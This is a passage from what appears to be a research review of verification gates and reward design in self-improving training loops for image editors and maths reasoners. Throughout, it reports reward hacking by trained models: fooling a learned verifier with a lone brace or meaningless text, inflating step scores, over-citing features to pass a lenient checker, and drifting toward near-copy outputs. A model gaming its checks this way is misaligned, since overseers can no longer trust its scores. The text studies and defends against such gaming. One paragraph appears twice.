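A no-op fails the gain part of the required-state check if it scores below the minimum of 0.45. An S-shaped curve with steepness k and shift m converts gain into a score, and it puts a no-op below the minimum only if km is greater than about 0.20. Otherwise, the no-op would have to fail on something else, such as validity, to be rejected.

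After the gate, the Critic selects the passing candidate with the highest reward. At this stage, a high preservation score can again make up for a low execution score. A candidate with scores of 0.41 for execution and 0.95 for preservation has a geometric mean of 0.62 and would rank above the valid edit with 0.60 and 0.55. The gate sets a lower limit on how faint an edit can be, but the ranking may still favour edits just above that limit.

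The Critic uses a frozen copy of the editor's vision-language model, so its standards can't change during training, unlike those of the self-grading model built by Yuan and colleagues. But the editor can still learn to produce images that the Critic wrongly accepts.

Other parts of the training data do contain copies. Thawkar and colleagues add identity pairs, in which the target is a copy of the source, to limit unwanted changes to the editor. These pairs are harmless if their instructions make a copy the correct answer, but the paper does not describe those instructions.

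### Which outputs the gate accepted

Thawkar and colleagues tested a broader version of the gate, which they call a verifier bank, on the 210-pair probe they had used to test rankings. Unlike the isolation gate, the verifier bank includes the object detector and the questions to the vision-language model. The table shows the share of each kind of output that the verifier bank accepted.

| Version of the gate | Valid edits | No-ops | Corrupted edits | Wrong edits |
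|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full verifier bank | 50.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Without the rubric checks | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Without the forbidden-state check | 45.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Without the region check | 61.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Without the object detector | 68.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Without the vision-language model check | 40.0% | 0% | 4.8% | 0% |
| With a relaxed preservation check | 56.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

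Without the rubric checks, the ungated combined score ranks a no-op above a valid edit about two-thirds of the time, but the gate still rejects every no-op. Under the odds formula for repeated loops, a filter that accepts half the valid edits and rejects every no-op would remove no-ops from the editor's outputs in one round, if training reproduced the accepted set exactly.

None of the changes let a no-op or a wrong edit through. The experiment doesn't show whether several checks reject these outputs or a single check that was never removed does. Of the removals, only that of the vision-language model check let invalid outputs through. The percentages in the table are all consistent with classes of 105 images, which would make the 4.8% five corrupted edits.

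Removing the detector raised the acceptance of valid edits by 18 percentage points and admitted nothing invalid, so these results don't support the claim in the paper's caption that every gate is necessary for keeping invalid candidates out. Thawkar and colleagues say they value zero false accepts above a higher yield because every accepted picture becomes a training target. That is a good reason to keep the vision-language model check, but it justifies keeping the detector only if the detector catches errors that the probe did not contain.

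Some of the acceptance rates are also hard to explain. If a candidate has to pass every check, removing one cannot lower the acceptance rate. Yet acceptance of valid edits fell from 50.5% to 45.7% without the forbidden-state check and to 40.0% without the vision-language model check. A change in the combined score probably didn't cause this, because the ungated rankings for these two versions match those of the full version to three decimal places. Removing the checks must have changed something else in the gate, or the table contains an error.

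The detector's result is also odd, because the detector applies only to additions, which make up one-seventh of the pairs. If each kind of edit supplied the same number of valid examples, additions could account for a rise of at most 14.3 points, but the actual rise was 18.1. The differences between versions are therefore weak evidence about what each check contributes. The evidence that the gate rejects no-ops and wrong edits is stronger, since it did so in all seven versions.

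### Training with and without the gate

In the main experiment, Thawkar and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 on edits that passed the gate for object isolation. The table compares this run with an earlier loop they report, which had no gate.

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 1 | 4 |
| Candidates per instruction | 4 | 2 |
| Training steps | 400 | 512 (128 per round) |
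| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| ImgEdit score (out of 5) | 4.36 to 4.60 | 4.36 to 4.45 |
| GEdit-Bench score (out of 10) | 7.39 to 8.31 (+12.4%) | 7.33 to 8.10 (+10.5%) |

The gated run did better than the ungated run on both benchmarks. On ImgEdit its gain was more than twice as large, and three repetitions with different random seeds scored 4.58, 4.60 and 4.62. On GEdit-Bench the ungated run's gain was more than four-fifths of the gated run's, but the two runs had different starting scores, which suggests that the researchers scored them differently there.

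The largest improvement was in object isolation, where the score rose from 3.41 to 4.26. The trained editor did better than the original on 71 examples, the same on 27 and worse on 19. When the Critic chose the best of four outputs from the original editor, the score was 4.22, so a single attempt by the trained editor was about as good as the Critic's pick of four from the original. With eight outputs to choose from, the score reached 4.45, so the original editor could still produce better edits than the trained editor averaged in one attempt.

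This editor did not learn to copy its input. On GEdit-Bench, the score that covers instruction following rose from 8.11 to 9.05. On Complex-Edit, a benchmark of instructions with several parts, the instruction-following score rose from 9.69 to 9.75. An editor that returned unchanged images would have scored much lower on both.

It's harder to say how much of the improvement came from the gate, because the gated run also generated twice as many candidates per instruction, which gives the Critic better pictures to choose from. For object isolation, the best of two outputs from the original editor scored 3.89, compared with 4.22 for the best of four. The gated run also used a higher learning rate, drew extra source images for under-represented kinds of edit, and started from an existing set of added weights whose origin the paper does not explain.

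The ungated loop also did not test what happens when a faulty score selects the training data. Thawkar and colleagues say that the gated run left rejected candidates out of fine-tuning, which implies that the ungated run trained on them. By its final round, the ungated run had collected 302 accepted candidates, 546 rejected ones and 127 replay examples. The accepted candidates were mostly colour changes, with only three clean removals and two clean replacements.

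Training on nearly every candidate is different from training on those that a biased score ranks highest. If valid edits and no-ops enter the training data at the same rate, their ratio in the odds formula does not change, so there is little reason to expect a collapse. A stricter test would use a scalar reward to select targets from the same candidates. Thawkar and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither this comparison nor one with randomly selected targets.

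Much of the overall gain also came from edits that the gate did not target. ImgEdit's overall score averages nine kinds of edit. Object isolation contributed about 39% of the improvement, and the other eight, whose scores rose by 0.13 to 0.34 points each, contributed the rest. Learning to isolate objects may have improved other edits, particularly those that combine several changes. But fine-tuning may also have made the images cleaner in ways the judge rewards, which could happen without a gate.

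The ablation tested the verifier bank on seven kinds of edit that did not include isolation, while the main training run used the narrower isolation reward, which checks the background and the object. The ablation's 50.5% acceptance rate therefore does not describe the gate used for the main result. Thawkar and colleagues also trained another editor with a verifier bank for four kinds of edit. Its ImgEdit score rose by 5.3%, compared with 5.5% for the isolation reward, so the broader gate worked about as well but no better.

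The same method improved a second editor, Step1X-Edit, from 3.86 to 4.16 on ImgEdit and from 6.69 to 7.24 on GEdit-Bench, so the gains are less likely to depend on a peculiarity of Qwen-Image-Edit. But automatic judges, mainly GPT-4o for ImgEdit and GPT-4.1 for GEdit-Bench, produced all of these scores.

### Experiments that change only how scores combine

Reinforcement-learning experiments offer closer comparisons, because researchers can keep the model, data and judge the same and change only the formula. *DARS* (Cao, Cao et al., 2026) did this with a two-part image editor, in which a planner turns the instruction into a written plan and a renderer produces the picture from that plan. The plan has four fields: what to modify, what to preserve, what the whole scene should look like, and tips for the renderer.

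A judge scores each field from 0 to 1 by answering yes/no questions about the plan and the finished picture. The planner's reward is

λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂g₁ + λ₃s₃g₁g₂ + λ₄s₄g₁g₂g₃

where s₁ to s₄ are the scores for the fields in that order, each λ is a weight, and each g is 1 if the field's score reaches its minimum and 0 otherwise. Preservation therefore earns nothing until the requested modification has succeeded well enough. Suppose an unchanged picture scores 0 for modification, 1 for preservation and 0.5 for each of the other fields. A plain average gives it 0.5, and the gated reward gives it 0.

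The table shows the results on GEdit-Bench and on RISE-Bench, which tests edits that require reasoning.

| Planner's reward | RISE-Bench | GEdit-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 24.92 | 7.28 |
| Weighted sum | 26.31 | 7.57 |
| Gated sum | 27.50 | 7.86 |

The gated reward gave the best results, but adding the gates helped only about as much as choosing better weights. Moving from a plain average to a weighted sum added 1.39 points on RISE-Bench, and the gates added another 1.19. On GEdit-Bench, each step added 0.29 points. The results support making credit for preservation depend on execution, much as Zhao and colleagues' multiplied reward does. However, the gates applied only to the planner, while the renderer kept an ordinary weighted reward, so the experiment does not test whether a gate stops a renderer from copying its input.

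*H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) makes a similar comparison in mathematics. Its reward depends on whether the answer is correct and on a judge's score for the reasoning, from 1 to 5. With the hard gate, a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns between 0.6 and 1, depending on the judge's score. A soft gate allows wrong answers some reward, and without a gate the reward is the sum of the two scores. Accuracy was 45.65% with the hard gate, 41.30% with the soft gate and 39.13% with none.

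The order is what one would expect, but the differences are tiny. The dataset has 151 problems, 105 of them for training. On the remaining 46, those percentages correspond to 21, 19 and 18 correct answers. A more useful result is that, without the gate, 34.2% of incorrect answers had a reasoning score of at least 3, so convincing but wrong solutions were common enough to distort training. The hard gate gives them no reward, but only if the program marks them as wrong. Most of these problems require a proof, so the judge also determines what counts as correct.

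*What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's 2026 account of training language models, describes an agent that raised its reward by improving secondary behaviours while its answers got worse. Making those rewards conditional on correctness ended the hacking. The report also recommends gating secondary rewards in this way instead of adjusting their weights, as long as a fair share of attempts earn some credit for correctness.

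Gating does not always improve training. When Zhang and colleagues built conditions on logic and factual accuracy into a training reward, the model did no better than one trained with ordinary GRPO. They conclude that merging separate scores into one number brings back the original problem. But their reward was also much weaker than a hard gate. A reasoning step that failed a condition still received the lower of its logic and accuracy scores, which could be almost 0.5. If every component ran from 0 to 1, all the steps together contributed at most 1 point out of 4.5. The result shows that a mild penalty with little weight had no measurable effect, but it is little evidence about whether excluding failures altogether would help.

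When Zhang and colleagues built conditions on logic and factual accuracy into a training reward, the model did no better than one trained with ordinary GRPO. They conclude that merging separate scores into one number brings back the original problem. But their reward was far from a hard gate. A reasoning step that failed a condition still received the lower of its logic and accuracy scores, which could be almost 0.5. If every component ran from 0 to 1, all the steps together contributed at most 1 point out of 4.5. The experiment therefore found no measurable effect from a mild penalty with little weight, and it gives little evidence about the effect of excluding failures altogether.

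### A judge with a checklist

A judge can also apply a hard rule if its instructions include one. In *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge that works through a checklist. Their system, Edit-R1, is different from the Edit-R1 that damaged backgrounds in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

A vision-language model first turns the instruction into ten yes/no questions. Three or four concern the requested change, three or four concern what should stay the same, and the rest concern image quality. The judge answers each question with 1 or 0, using 0 when it is unsure, then scores the edit from 0 to 10. The judge is instructed to give a score of 0 if the edited image is nearly identical to the original. This rule acts as a hard gate against unchanged edits, but only if the judge follows it.

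Other failures can still be offset by success on the main request. In one example, the instruction is to turn a modern garage containing a white and a black sports car into a Chinese-style garage. The edited picture has the right style, but both cars have changed. The judge marks the two questions about the cars as failed but gives the edit a 7 because the style was the main request. Thawkar and colleagues' gate would exclude this picture if the specification required the cars to stay the same. A graded score keeps more usable edits in training, but it also rewards edits that make unwanted changes like these.

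The checklist appears to make the judge more accurate. Before the final stage of training, a version that only wrote out its reasoning agreed with human preferences on 68.9% of pairs, while a version that also used the checklist and filtered training examples agreed on 75.4%. Further training on about 10,000 human comparisons raised this to 82.2%, on a test that left out pairs people found too close to call. The gate for object isolation needs no human comparisons, but someone has to design its checks for each kind of edit.

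With this judge as the reward, FLUX.1 Kontext's GEdit-Bench score rose from 5.77 to 6.24, and Qwen-Image-Edit's rose from 7.45 to 7.50. People also preferred the trained FLUX.1 Kontext: the share of comparisons it won was 23.2 percentage points higher than the share it lost. Guo and colleagues did not train an editor without the rule about unchanged images or report how often the judge applies it, so how much the rule contributed to these gains is unknown.

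## What a strict gate costs

A hard gate keeps bad edits out of training, but it also rejects good ones. The verifier bank that Thawkar and colleagues tested rejected about half of the valid edits in their probe. In filtered fine-tuning, a false reject doesn't train the editor on a bad example, but it discards a correct one that the loop has already used computing time to generate.

An instruction produces a training target only if at least one of its K candidates is both valid and accepted. If the gate accepts a fraction a of valid edits and makes no false accepts, the earlier formula for finding a valid candidate becomes

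1 − (1 − ap)ᴷ

The table compares a gate that accepts every valid edit with one that accepts half.

| Chance that an attempt is valid | All accepted, K = 4 | All accepted, K = 8 | Half accepted, K = 4 | Half accepted, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 87% | 98% |
| 20% | 59% | 83% | 34% | 57% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 10% | 18% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The stricter gate has little effect on easy edits but nearly halves the number of targets for hard ones. Generating eight candidates instead of four recovers most of the lost targets, so for edits that the editor can sometimes make, false rejects mainly increase the sampling needed.

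### Samples per training target

Thawkar and colleagues measured how often a source image yielded at least one candidate that passed the gate. The rate rose from 12.5% to 20.3% after they trained the Planner, the model that writes the instructions, for 16 steps. The training used instructions for which some candidates had passed and others had failed.

At four candidates per source, these rates mean about 32 generated pictures per training target before the Planner's training and 20 after it. The paper doesn't give the number of candidates used in this comparison, so these figures assume four, as in the main run. If it was two, as in the earlier four-round loop, the figures would be 16 and 10.

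The improvement is uncertain. The percentages match 8 and 13 successes out of 64 source images, though they also match larger samples. If each group had only 64 images, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. There is better evidence that training the Planner improved the editor, whose ImgEdit score rose by 0.10 points, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across three training seeds.

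Bad instructions probably explain only a small part of the low pass rate. In a blinded audit, the Planner's instructions matched the photograph for 58 of 64 sources. The original editor scores 3.41 out of 5 even on object isolation, its weakest kind of edit, so one might expect more than one source in eight to yield an acceptable picture. Either the Planner's instructions were harder than the benchmark's, or the gate rejected many good edits.

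Other automatic pipelines also require a lot of sampling. *NoHumansRequired* (2026) describes a dataset of 720,000 editing examples that took millions of generations and automatic checks to produce.

### Which edits get through

A gate also changes the mix of edits in the training data, because some kinds pass more often than others. The best evidence comes from the ungated four-round loop that Thawkar and colleagues ran earlier, which accepted 302 candidates and rejected 546. Most of the accepted candidates were colour edits, and only three were clean removals and two were clean replacements.

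It is unclear how this loop used the rejected candidates. The description of the later run implies that the earlier loop trained on them, but according to a note to the table of settings, rejected candidates never served as training targets. The 512 training steps don't settle the question, because there were 429 accepted and replay examples and 975 records in all. It is more likely that the Critic labelled the candidates and the loop ignored the labels, since otherwise the loop would have had a gate. If so, the records show which candidates a gate would have let through, not which ones the editor learned from.

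The gate rejected 92% of removals and 96% of replacements, which implies about 38 removal candidates and 50 replacement candidates. The loop therefore needed roughly 13 candidates per clean removal and 25 per clean replacement, compared with 2.8 per accepted candidate overall. A developer wanting a balanced training set would have to generate many more candidates for these edits.

Many of these rejections may have been mistakes. Replacement is the original editor's best category on ImgEdit, at 4.72 out of 5, yet the Critic rejected nearly all of its replacements. In the ranking probe, the Critic picked the stronger of two replacements 97% of the time. It may rank replacements well but set its minimums too high for edits that change a large part of the picture. The instructions in the loop may also have been unusually difficult. The records don't show which explanation is right.

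Training the Planner could make the skew worse. The Planner learns from instructions that the editor sometimes carries out successfully, so it may propose fewer of those the editor always fails. The pass rate would then rise partly because the Planner avoids the edits that most need improvement. However, all 13 scheduled kinds of instruction appeared in the audit of 64 sources, which is some evidence that the range of instructions has not narrowed severely.

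### Edits that the editor never makes

More sampling helps only if the editor sometimes succeeds. An editor that makes a valid edit 5% of the time needs 59 candidates for a 95% chance of at least one.

If the editor can't carry out an instruction at all, repeated sampling can do harm, because every picture the gate accepts would be a bad training target. If the gate wrongly accepts 1% of invalid outputs, the chance that at least one passes is 8% with eight candidates and 47% with 64. Developers who respond to a low pass rate by sampling more therefore need a gate with a very low false-accept rate.

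Thawkar and colleagues chose object isolation because the editor did it badly on average but sometimes well. In a test with 75 examples, the average isolation scored 2.97 out of 5, and choosing the best of five attempts raised the score by 1.86 points. The same procedure added 0.59 points for adjustments, 0.49 for removals, and 0.25 to 0.28 for each of action changes, replacements and style changes. Scores for the last three were already near the maximum, so selection could add little.

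A loop also needs a way to recognise the better attempts. When the task is to isolate an object, a program can check whether the background is plain and the object complete. An instruction to make a jacket warmer in colour has many acceptable results, and the good ones differ from the mediocre ones mainly in visual quality. If a gate accepts them all and the ranking after it is uninformative, the training target is on average no better than the editor's usual output, so training on it changes the editor little.

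This appears to have happened with adjustment edits, where even the best internal signal captured only 30% of the possible improvement. Comparing candidates in pairs captured 9%, and a program that matched colours captured 4%. After training on object isolation, the editor improved by 0.14 points on adjustments.

With the second editor, Step1X-Edit, training preserved most of the gains from selection. In a single attempt, the trained editor achieved 57% of the possible improvement on removals, compared with 61% for the Critic's choices, and 21% on isolation, compared with 30%. Weakness in recognising good edits limited how much the editor could learn from them.

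### When every candidate fails

A strict gate can also stop reinforcement learning from making progress. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, so if every output fails the gate, the reward teaches the model nothing. A near miss and a complete failure count the same. With G outputs and a probability p that each passes, the chance that all the rewards are equal is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

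For p = 0.05 and G = 4, this is about 81%. The first term covers groups in which everything passes, which matters less because the model can already do those tasks. The second covers groups in which everything fails, so the model gets no guidance on the tasks it finds hardest. If the training objective penalises departures from a reference model, that penalty still applies and may undo earlier learning.

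In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) measured how often this happens in mathematics. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt at 45.6% of the problems in MATH, a standard collection, and 82.9% of those in the harder DAPO set. One pass of GRPO lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model did only slightly better.

One remedy is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The simplest way to use it is to multiply the step scores into a single reward, but this caused reward hacking. The step scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers barely changed.

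VeriGate uses the step scores only when every answer to a problem is wrong. If some answers are right and others wrong, it uses ordinary GRPO, so a high step score can't outweigh an incorrect answer. If all are right, it adds no step scores. When all are wrong, it gives each step the sum of its own score and those of every later step in the same answer:

cⱼ = rⱼ + rⱼ₊₁ + … + r_S

Here rⱼ is the score for step j and S is the last step. VeriGate then subtracts the average of these sums across all answers to the problem and divides by their standard deviation. A step gets a positive advantage if it leads to a better continuation than average.

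The table shows results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on AMC (competition problems) and GSM8K (school-level word problems). The last column is the unweighted average of the percentages on all six tests in the study.

| Training signal | AMC | GSM8K | Six-test average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only (GRPO) | 15.10 | 71.11 | 24.8 |
| Product of step scores on every problem | 3.61 | 31.16 | 10.0 |
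| Product of step scores when all answers fail | 25.30 | 71.00 | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step advantages on every problem | 7.23 | 67.7 | 21.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.71 | 72.10 | 27.8 |

Restricting the step scores to failed groups, where GRPO had no signal, made the largest difference. With this restriction, even the simple product slightly improved on GRPO, although it did great damage when used everywhere.

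With VeriGate, the two models' average scores across six tests rose by 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements of about 20% and 12%, which look larger because they are averages of relative gains. For example, the larger model's rise from 6.67% to 10.00% on one competition counts as a 50% gain, though it would be a single extra problem on a 30-problem test.

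The fallback also applies where step scores are least reliable. The process reward model separated correct from incorrect solutions reasonably well on MATH problems but much less well on DAPO. On a selected set of hard problems, VeriGate's reasoning scored better under a second process reward model, but the share of correct answers stayed close to zero with every method.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every sum, or multiplying every sum by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. This protects against some stylistic tricks, but a trick that adds a little to every step's score adds more to the sums for early steps, which have more steps after them, and for longer answers. A model could therefore still benefit from padding its answers.

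An image-editing loop could use a similar fallback, but the choice of score would matter. If every candidate for "isolate the red shirt" fails and the fallback score includes how well the original photograph is preserved, an untouched photograph may rank first, and training would move the editor towards copying its input. Scoring only progress on the requested change would avoid this.

### Running out of tasks

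Loops that write their own tasks can also run short of useful ones. In the Python experiment by Pu and colleagues, only about 0.7% of proposed tasks entered the training pool late in training under the strict gate. In a run where both roles learned from real program outputs, the model improved quickly for about 160 steps while new tasks were arriving, then more slowly until about step 440 by practising on old tasks. After that it stopped improving.

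The loop generated 128 proposals per step (8 prompts with 16 responses each). If the 0.7% applies to all of them, the pool gained about one new task per step.

Loosening the gate did not help in the leak-rate tests. The share of proposals entering the pool stayed flat up to a leak rate of 20% and increased only at rates where training collapsed.

This is good evidence that the gate was not the main cause of the shortage. If the gate had been rejecting most proposals, admitting a fifth of its rejects would have raised the share entering the pool from under 1% to nearly 20%. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to the narrow range of task difficulty that suits the solver. They suggest occasionally adding outside tasks or planning the order of difficulty, but they tested neither.

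Image-editing loops may be less prone to this problem because every new photograph provides material for new instructions. Thawkar and colleagues made only one pass over one collection of photographs, so their results do not show how long the supply would last.

### What loosening a gate can cost

Researchers can measure false rejects better in mathematics, where they can compare a verifier's decisions with known answers. A rule-based verifier extracts the final answer from a solution and applies fixed rules to decide whether it matches the known answer. Its precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and its recall is the share of correct answers that it accepts.

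*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three such verifiers on solutions from a strong model. Precision was above 99%, but recall averaged 86% and fell to 78% on one difficult problem set. The verifiers failed to match equivalent answers such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Recall tended to be lower for stronger models, which solve more of the problems whose answers are hard to match by rule.

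To recover these answers, Huang and colleagues used a small language model to recheck whatever the rules had rejected. This raised the trained model's average score on six mathematics tests from 55.0 to 57.3 and increased training time by about a quarter. The gain was larger (3.6 points) on general science questions, where the rules accepted only 47% of correct answers.

They then fine-tuned the small model to be a better verifier. On the answers the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 training iterations with this verifier, the reward suddenly jumped while the answers got worse, according to scores from GPT-4o as an independent judge. The model being trained had learned to fool the verifier with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of meaningless text. The trained model's best score before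 the collapse was 55.6, barely higher than with the rules alone. On another problem set, switching to the fine-tuned verifier lowered the score from 58.7 to 55.5.

The original small model was not exploited in training, but in a separate test it accepted empty symbols as correct 23.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model being trained was too weak to find this flaw. A different kind of verifier that gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning was much more robust. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training.

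More recent measurements confirm that false rejects are common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% of which were correct. In the same work, repairing the false rejects raised accuracy from 51.82% to 54.46%, close to the gain Huang and colleagues got from their untrained verifier.

Replacing the rules with a language model can make both kinds of error more common. On 500 mathematics problems, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports 52 false rejects and no false accepts for a rule-based verifier, compared with 81 false rejects and 168 false accepts for a language model.

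Some false rejections are easy to fix. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers in ways that provably kept their meaning and checked whether four verifiers still accepted them. Acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. For one widely used verifier in its default configuration, whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop at the end of an answer, caused 93% of the failures. Fixing those failures alone would raise that verifier's acceptance from 79.9% to about 98.6%, and ignoring a final full stop would not make it accept a wrong number.

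Loosening the comparison itself is riskier. Another verifier in Xin's audit treated numbers as equal if they differed by no more than one part in 10,000. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the correct number was smaller. A developer should therefore find out why a gate rejects valid outputs before lowering its minimums. In the image-editing probe, for example, removing the object detector was harmless, but removing the vision-language model check was not.

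### When a false reject is cheaper

Random false rejects and random false accepts do broadly similar damage. Gupta and Joshi compare two runs from a code-generation experiment, each with error rates that added up to 70%. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejects, 14.6 when most were false accepts, and 20.8 without errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found an even smaller difference. The best test reward was 0.896 with 50% false rejects and 5% false accepts, and 0.878 with the rates swapped. These were mostly single runs, and according to the paper, they do not show that either kind of error is generally preferable.

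The difference grows when a model can learn to cause the error. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) argues that false accepts are more directly connected to reward hacking because they reward the model for being wrong. But not every false accept is dangerous. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which weak software tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on other problems.

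False rejects do more harm when they fall mainly on difficult tasks. One verifier in the survey, which judged answers without a reference solution, rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A model trained with it would get little credit for solving anything new. False rejects also do more harm under GRPO than under filtered fine-tuning, because GRPO can train the model away from the rejected answer.

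But false accepts also do the most harm on difficult tasks. If 80% of an editor's outputs are valid and the gate accepts all of them along with 5% of the invalid ones, about 1% of the training targets will be wrong. If only 5% of the outputs are valid, the same gate will make about 49% of the targets wrong. A gate that accepted no invalid outputs but rejected half the valid ones would need twice as many samples per target, though all its targets would be correct.

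The outcome of repeated loops depends on which invalid outputs pass. Suppose 5% of an editor's outputs are valid, and a gate accepts half of the valid outputs and 5% of the invalid ones. In the first case, every kind of invalid output has the same 5% chance of passing. In the second, one kind, such as a near-copy, makes up 5% of the invalid outputs and always passes, while the rest always fail. The table applies the odds formula for repeated loops, which assumes that training reproduces the accepted set exactly.

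| Round | Valid share if errors are spread evenly | Valid share if one kind always passes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 34% | 34% |
| 2 | 84% | 21% |
| 3 | 98% | 12% |

After one round, the two loops look the same. In the first loop, valid edits pass ten times as often as any kind of failure and soon take over. In the second, near-copies pass twice as often as valid edits, so they take over. If the gate accepted every valid edit, the valid share in the second loop would stay at 51% after the first round instead of falling. False rejects therefore do fairly little harm as long as no kind of invalid edit passes reliably, but once one kind does, false rejects help it spread.

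## When the gate itself makes mistakes

The gate that Thawkar and colleagues tested accepted none of the unchanged, corrupted or wrong edits in their probe. But a gate that sometimes accepts invalid outputs can also pass a test of that size. If it accepts a fraction f of invalid outputs, the probability that it rejects all of n independent ones is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on f:

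f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The bound is about 1.4% for 210 invalid outputs and 2.8% for 105. The probe had 210 pairs, but it probably had 105 outputs of each invalid kind, because all eight nonzero acceptance rates in the ablation correspond to whole numbers out of 105. With 210 outputs, all eight counts would have to be even. So 2.8% is the safer bound for no-ops and for wrong edits.

A false-accept rate this low can still do damage when valid candidates are rare. If a fraction p of candidates are valid and the gate accepts a fraction a of them, the share of accepted targets that are valid is

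pa / (pa + (1 − p)f)

The table uses the measured acceptance rate for valid edits, a = 50.5%.

| Share of candidates that are valid | Valid targets if f = 1.4% | Valid targets if f = 2.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 95% |
| 10% | 80% | 67% |
| 5% | 65% | 49% |

If one candidate in ten is valid, up to one accepted target in five could be invalid under the first bound, and one in three under the second. These are the worst cases consistent with the test results, and the true false-accept rate could be zero. To be confident that 95% of the targets are valid at the same share of valid candidates, a developer would need f below about 0.3%. Establishing that bound takes a test in which the gate rejects all of roughly 1,000 invalid outputs.

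The bound also assumes that the test outputs are a random sample of what the editor gets wrong. Thawkar and colleagues made their test outputs deliberately, so the 105 exact copies show how the gate handles such copies but provide much less evidence about other errors, such as a photograph with a faint tint or a cut-out shirt missing part of its collar.

### Errors that training finds

Even a random sample of the editor's failures goes out of date once training starts. Suppose one in 1,000 invalid outputs has a flaw that always gets past the gate, such as a missing collar on an otherwise clean cut-out, and the gate rejects all the others. A probe of 105 invalid outputs would contain no example of this flaw about 90% of the time.

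If 10% of candidates are valid and the gate accepts 50.5% of them, pictures with the flaw make up only 1.8% of the first round's targets. But under the odds formula, they spread like the near-copies that always passed the gate in the earlier example. After seven rounds, they make up just over half of the editor's outputs. The gate's false-accept rate rises from 0.1% to 100% after one round because every remaining invalid output has the flaw.

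In this example, the gate and the probe stay the same, so rerunning the original probe would give the same reassuring result in every round. But the probe's pictures came from an earlier version of the editor, so developers need to test the gate on new outputs from the current one.

### Which verifier errors did harm

Measuring this process in a real training run requires a true score for every output, which image editing lacks. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task that has one. A program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. These features have only 124,416 combinations, so the researchers could compute exactly which ones determine each decision. A 4-billion-parameter language model had to explain decisions by citing the relevant features. The true reward combined precision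 (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (the share of necessary features cited), with small penalties for long explanations and wrong decisions.

A model was trained for 150 steps against the exact verifier and against several faulty ones. One of these, the sufficiency verifier, checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so a model could pass by citing nearly every feature. On 96 held-out examples, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In one explanation from late in training, the model cited eight features when three determined the decision.

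The table shows the verifier's score at the end of training and the true reward on held-out examples. Where a cell has two numbers, they come from two random seeds.

| Verifier | Fault | Verifier's own score | True reward (0.731 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant features | 1.000 | 0.692 |
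| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| 5% noise | Misreads features at random | 0.814 | 0.821 |
| 15% noise | Misreads features at random | 0.515, 0.346 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% noise | Misreads features at random | 0.456 | 0.641 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one rule | 0.619, 0.458 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.961, 0.975 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | Extracts the cited features imperfectly | 1.000 | 0.865 |

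The verifier with outdated rules did little harm even though its scores were far too low. Training used only the score differences between attempts at the same problem, and this verifier still ranked the attempts nearly correctly. The outcome-only verifier gave almost every attempt full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal.

The verifier's score was a poor indicator of what the model had learned. The score reached 1.000 both with the language-model judge, which did no measurable harm, and with the sufficiency verifier.

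Random noise did more damage than Arunkumar and colleagues suggest when they describe it as merely diluting the signal. With 30% noise, the true reward ended at 0.641, about as low as with the sufficiency verifier. They applied the noise to each feature separately, so even 15% noise affected about 80% of the explanations. But the noisy verifier's own score was also low, unlike the sufficiency verifier's, so a developer would have seen that something was wrong.

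Before training, they also measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counted as half. The error was 0.208 for the sufficiency verifier and 0.030 for a verifier with coarse categories. The ungated editing score of Thawkar and colleagues had a selection error of 0.539 between valid edits and no-ops. Selection error predicted damage better when the researchers also accounted for its direction. When the same amount of misranking reached the model, verifiers that on average overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them.

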